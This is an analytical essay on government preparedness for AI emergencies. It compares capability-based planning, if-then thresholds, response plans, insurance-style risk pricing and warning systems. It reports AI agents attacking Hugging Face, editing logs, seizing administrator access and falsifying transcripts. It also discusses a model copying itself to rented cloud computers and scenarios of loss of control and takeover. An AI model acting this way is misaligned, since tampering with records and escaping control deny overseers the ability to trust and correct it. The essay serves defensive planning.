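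None of these checks will help if agents have altered the records. The Hugging Face agents edited some logs they could reach. OpenAI had recorded the transcripts separately, and the investigators found no sign that any agent had changed one afterwards. The message board was less secure, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out.

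A company could reduce this risk by copying every action and message, as it happens, to a system that its agents can't reach. But the copy would also preserve any false entries. To detect those, investigators would need a second record of what the computers actually did, one that the agents also couldn't influence.

All these checks take time, which an emergency may not allow. The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July, the investigators arrived on 29 July, and they published their report on 26 August. An official who had to decide in the first days of their work would have had only the draft of 1 August. In that draft, the investigators said they couldn't reach confident conclusions. They had seen less than a third of the relevant activity, and they didn't yet know that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

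## Preparing when forecasts cannot be relied on

An official who must act before investigators have finished, without a probability estimate she can trust, depends on arrangements made beforehand. Weather services and epidemic agencies have many of these, including agreed data formats, permanent teams, known contacts, legal authority, exercises, and reviews after each event. Most would be useful even if every forecast were poor. The evidence that these arrangements help is much stronger for some than for others.

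### Practices that need no forecast

Forecasting teams had practised using a shared data format for influenza forecasts, so a format already existed when the American COVID-19 forecasting hub opened in April 2020. Beijing's count of SARS cases in 2003 left out patients in military hospitals because the city had no common reporting system.

The best evidence for permanent teams and legal authority comes from finance. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, compares the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries could rescue banks quickly, partly because the agencies and much of the law already existed. In 2020, the WHO could declare an emergency but couldn't make governments follow its advice, and each country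 chose its own response.

WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. British officials and security companies shared what they knew through informal contacts, which may have sped up the response. But these contacts didn't reach everyone, and some health service trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. A forecast of the attack would have added little, because Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months earlier and many organisations had not installed it.

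Australia had no such contacts to rely on in 2026, and OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

Exercises have weaker support. People interviewed by Wilkinson and colleagues valued them, but that doesn't show whether an exercise improved a later response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a simulated crisis. Four runs might reveal disagreement about who is in charge, but not how participants would perform in a real emergency.

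Reviews of past crises have changed institutions, though sometimes in ways that suit only the last crisis. The British government centralised its response to cyber crises after WannaCry, but after SARS its planners assumed that the next new disease would cause an outbreak about as small as SARS. Lessons about the response, such as who failed to call whom, probably apply most widely, because the same failure could occur in a very different event.

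Mengesha and colleagues cite the Chatham House paper as evidence that governments built their response networks during these crises, not before them. This is partly right, since the G20 group of large economies became the main forum for economic policy only in 2008, and much of the cooperation on WannaCry was improvised. But Wilkinson and colleagues stress that crises speed up the use of existing mandates and procedures but "rarely create them from scratch". Even the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up after the 2008 crisis, replaced an older body. Three crises, chosen for their differences, can't show how much preparation is enough, but they do suggest that governments can improvise links between institutions more easily than they can improvise new institutions.

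### From risks to functions

Some governments already plan for consequences that many disasters share, such as disruption to transport, utilities and health care. Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria of the OECD told the National Academies workshop that the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden had each done so. Spain was working out how to switch its factories to making whatever a crisis required, instead of stockpiling for particular events.

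Capability-based planning comes from defence planning and is meant for deep uncertainty, in which experts can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Planners collect many different scenarios, identify the functions each would require of a government, and prepare the functions that recur, without first ranking the scenarios by likelihood.

Mengesha and colleagues apply it to four classes of AI emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. A library of the scenarios people find most alarming would be lopsided. Of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list of functions that planners drew from the set.

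To limit this, Mengesha and colleagues choose three either-or questions for each class in advance. For loss of control, they ask whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have been improving themselves. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looks for a scenario that fits each combination. If several fit, it chooses the most severe.

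This procedure shows the team's choices, but the scenarios still depend on them. Another team could ask other questions, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The four classes have eight combinations each, for a total of 32, but the pilot library has 28 scenarios, so at least four combinations have no scenario. The scenarios also fit a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. A government that expected slow progress could fairly object that the library already assumes a forecast.

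### A model that copies itself to rented computers

One example is an unreleased model that copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. Planners can work out what a government would have to do without knowing how likely such an escape is.

Somebody would first have to notice the emergency. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which a company's safety staff fear that a model may soon break out and copy itself to a remote data centre, but can't tell from tests whether it is planning to. Detection would then depend on someone seeing the copying or its effects. The developer might find a huge data transfer in its network logs, the cloud company might notice a strange new customer, or a victim might report an attack, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

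It may also be unclear who should respond to an AI emergency. Suppose an engineer at a cloud company notices that an unknown customer is running a very large model. She could call the police about a stolen credit card, a cybersecurity agency about an intrusion, or the AI developer, and each might assume that another was dealing with it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, which would require few resources.

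The lead agency would need legal authority to see the customer's records and have the machines turned off. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency powers to demand data and impose temporary restrictions, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Such powers generally don't apply in other countries, so if the machines are abroad, the agency needs a counterpart there who has similar powers and can be reached in an emergency.

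Turning machines off stops an AI only if responders find every copy of it. If there are five copies and responders have a 90% chance of finding each, independently of the others, they have only a 59% chance of finding them all. A shutdown switch in the developer's service wouldn't reach copies running elsewhere. Responders would also have to save the files and logs before cutting the power, or investigators would have little to examine.

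This response would fail at some point. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. For the impossible cases, he calls for immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack. If copies had spread across hundreds of providers, well-protected power and water systems might matter more than the power to close accounts.

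Most of these preparations would also help if a foreign state had stolen the model and rented computers to run it. Capability-based planning is designed to find preparations that help in emergencies with such different causes.

### Rating the functions and choosing among them

In Mengesha and colleagues' method, a function is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off access to computing power. For each scenario, a rater asks whether the function is needed, whether a competent government could provide it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without the function. The rater then gives reasons before scoring the function from 1 to 3 on its effectiveness and from 1 to 3 on its harm to others.

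Timing can change the answers, so she rates the function at the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could reach its target. For the self-copying model, an order to cut off rented computers might be needed, essential and impossible to improvise. It might score 3 for effectiveness while there were few copies. It might score 1 for harm if officials closed a single account, and 2 or 3 if they had to shut down a data centre that hospitals also used.

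A government can then use any of several decision rules to choose functions. A function's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which the function meets the conditions.

| Decision rule | Conditions a function must meet in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | It meets a need, helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
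| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | It is load-bearing, and the scenario threatens human survival |

Suppose a round-the-clock contact desk would help a little in 20 of the 28 scenarios but be decisive in none, while a power to cut off computers would be decisive in six without causing severe harm and useless in the rest. The desk would then score 71% under the no-regret rule and zero under the decisive-only rule, while the cut-off power would score 21% under both, so the choice of rule determines which measure ranks higher.

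These rules ignore likelihood, but they still weight scenarios by counting each one equally. Adding five cyberattack scenarios to the library would therefore raise the score of everything that helps against cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues recognise this but prefer equal counting to explicit weights, which would bring back the forecasts they are trying to avoid.

In the pilot, the team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 functions it had listed, each at most twice. With 28 scenarios, that covers 364 of the 1,820 possible pairings of function and scenario. Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds up, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk it will accept.

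All five rules require a function to help at least partly, so they tend to favour the same functions, and their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Broad functions also have an advantage. For example, almost any crisis requires institutions to mobilise, but mobilising them scored just 4% under the decisive-only rule. Containing AI systems already in use scored highest under that rule, at 32%.

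Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Up to 12 of the 13 functions were essential in a single scenario, and 52 others remain unrated. If each of 12 essential functions independently had a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all of them were ready would be only 28%. All but one of the 13 generally had to be prepared in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks.

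Mengesha and colleagues call their ratings underpowered and treat the ranking as tentative. They add that a rating is an informed guess where no state has ever acted. They also measured only what scenarios would require of a generally competent government, not whether any actual government could provide it. They tried using language models as extra raters, which might save time, but they say researchers must first check such ratings against expert judgement. The pilot is good evidence that a small team can carry out the method, but very weak evidence about which functions a government should pay for.

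### Thresholds in place of dates

Mengesha and colleagues' method doesn't specify when a government should invest in a function. If-then commitments come closer to doing so. A developer or government names a dangerous capability (the "if") and the measures that will follow when tests detect it (the "then"), so nobody has to predict when the capability will appear. For example, if a model can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, then its developer will restrict access to it.

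A health agency that had planned to start preparing when OpenAI raised its danger level for help with weapons would have started in 2025, even though the median forecaster hadn't expected the increase.

But the commitment depends on a reliable test. Suppose a government had promised to act when a model could complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were above or below that threshold depending on how testers treated cheating, so officials would have spent the first days arguing about whether the model had crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where this kind of disagreement can block joint action.

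A government that uses a threshold no longer has to predict when the danger will arrive, but it still has to predict how quickly the measured ability will grow from the trigger to the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every four months and the response takes eight months to build, the trigger has to sit at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability starts doubling every two months, the same trigger gives only four months' notice.

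Since the 2008 crisis, banks that score above set thresholds for importance to the world economy have automatically faced closer supervision and had to hold more capital, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe. Regulators can demand a bank's accounts, but officials who want to know what an AI model can do mostly rely on voluntary access or on the developer's own reports.

### Plans for one kind of emergency

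A response plan can be much more specific than a list of functions because it can name the people, orders and telephone numbers for one kind of event. Mengesha and colleagues cite a RAND outline that covers loss of control in depth and leaves out other threats. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends doing part of the work before an emergency, through better protection of model weights and a stronger safety culture among governments and developers.

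The more specific a plan is, the less useful it becomes if the emergency takes another form, as happened with Britain's influenza plan in 2020. Specific plans also go out of date. If a plan depends on a chain of five named officials, each with a 20% chance of leaving their post within a year, there is only a 33% chance that all five will still be there after a year. Regular drills would at least show which telephone numbers are wrong. Planning scenarios become outdated too. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the American scenarios of the mid-2000s continued to shape the official list of functions long after the threats had changed.

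Responders also need to know when to start using the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These are worth watching for, but a system that was good at deceiving people would show fewer signs of it. Denmark has a more general approach, which Santamaria described to the National Academies workshop. During a crisis, a group called the Pandora Cell works out how events could get worse and gives managers three to five concrete developments to look for. In an AI emergency, such a group might tell managers to watch for a second cloud company reporting the same strange customer.

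### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes trying to estimate probabilities, at least for some purposes. One group would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and a group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the process would repeat.

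Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Scenario writers imagine new disasters, and underwriters quantify them. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the two jobs independent, which seems wise because someone who has spent a month on a scenario may come to believe in it.

One example comes from American terrorism insurance. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. The estimates had to cover property damage, interrupted business and claims by injured workers.

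But that request was only for the cost of the bomb if it exploded, which an insurer can estimate by looking up which buildings and employees it covers, without knowing how likely the attack is. Carpenter and colleagues want an estimate of the likelihood too. If an AI disaster would cost $40 billion, an underwriter who expects it once in 200 years will put the average loss at $200 million a year, and one who expects it once in 2,000 years will put it at $20 million. The terrorism precedent supports estimating the cost but doesn't help choose between those two rates.

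In Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model, the process produces better estimates than a baseline that counts only disasters that have already happened. That baseline is easy to beat for AI emergencies, because it treats every unprecedented disaster as impossible. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process can't eliminate deep ambiguity, but they hope it will temper both complacency and overreaction. Vivid stories might work against this, because they often seem more believable than vague ones, even though each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly.

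The scenarios and cost estimates could be useful even without agreed probabilities. If a government learned that a failure at one cloud company would stop payments at half its hospitals, it could arrange a backup without knowing how often such failures occur.

### What the methods still need from the five conditions

| Method | Repeated events | Similar past events or known laws | No forecast feedback | Honest data | Independent instruments and analysts |
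|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based planning | Only to check the ratings | Partly, since the library must include something like the real event | No | Little, until a response begins | Only if AI systems do the rating |
| If-then commitments | No | Partly, since someone must think of the danger in order to test for it | Partly, since developers may try to stay below a published threshold | Yes | Yes, since a model may recognise the test |
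| Loss-of-control response plan | Only to check the plan | Yes, since it covers one kind of event | Little | Yes, to know that the event has begun | Only if responders rely on AI systems |
| *Dark Speculation* | Yes, to check the probabilities | Partly, to estimate costs | Yes, if people act on the probabilities | Yes, to estimate costs | Only if AI systems write or price the scenarios |

Of the conditions that forecasting depends on, honest data is the hardest to do without. A team can write a plan or rate a function using public information, but nobody can use either until someone reports that an emergency has started. Reporting laws and outside monitoring therefore matter at least as much to a government that has given up on forecasting as to one that hasn't.

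### The case for weak warnings

Warning systems are still worth building despite these difficulties. In *Engelsberg Ideas*, the security analyst Suzanne Raine separates warning from forecasting. A forecaster states a probability, whereas someone on watch must decide whether to raise the alarm now. Her article *Wise warnings matter even more in this age of pandemics* argues that the British government had identified a pandemic as a risk but had never made clear whose job it was to warn of one.

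Even a short warning can be valuable when harm grows quickly. When the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, cases outside China had risen thirteenfold in two weeks. If cases grew at a steady rate, governments warned a week earlier would have faced less than a third as many. Raine thinks the WHO could have warned them at least a month before it did.

A warning can be worth acting on even when it is probably false. Suppose an AI emergency has a 0.1% chance of starting in any week. A warning signal appears before 60% of emergencies and in 3% of ordinary weeks. When it appears, the chance of an emergency rises to only about 2%. A precaution is still worth taking if it costs less than 2% of the loss it would prevent. Calling in staff for the weekend would easily pass that test for most disasters, while shutting down a national cloud provider probably wouldn't.

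Power companies already do this. When a magnetic storm may be coming, grid operators often add generating capacity and prepare to reroute electricity, according to the National Academies. They have no plans to switch off the grid.

At these rates, such a system could wear out its users, with about 50 false alarms for every true one. The signal would appear once or twice a year, but a true alarm would come only about once in 32 years, so many officials would retire without seeing one. Raine warns that too many alarms make people ignore the important ones. An agency could learn the 3% figure within a few years by counting false alarms. To learn the 60% figure, it would need a record of emergencies, so it might never know how much reassurance to take from the absence of an alarm.

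A former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency makes a stronger case for acting on incomplete evidence in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). The article lists warnings that people discounted before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the *Challenger* accident, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. But a list of disasters leaves out the warnings that came to nothing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock said at a conference in June that people often have little ability to predict events and great confidence in their explanations afterwards (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

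The article's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on those examples, is a weekly council of AI companies and US security officials. The council would examine incidents and near misses and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation for them. One senior White House official would receive its assessment and have the authority to order tests or convene an emergency response. That official would have a clear duty to act, which many early warning proposals leave vague. The precedent is a cybersecurity partnership in which competing companies shared information about threats. The former director of the agency behind it calls it imperfect. Companies on the council could still withhold embarrassing information, but they would have to meet the same officials again a week later.

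Raine thinks watching and responding suits events that will happen sooner or later, such as floods and cyberattacks. For events that must never happen, among which she counts an AI takeover, she wants a plan to prevent them. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, measures success in a disaster by the harm avoided, so 4,000 deaths are a kind of success if there might have been 100,000. That standard works when responders can still limit the damage. If model weights are stolen or escape, an agency may have no way to get them back, even if it is correctly alerted. That is a good reason to secure the weights before any warning, as Somani and colleagues recommend.
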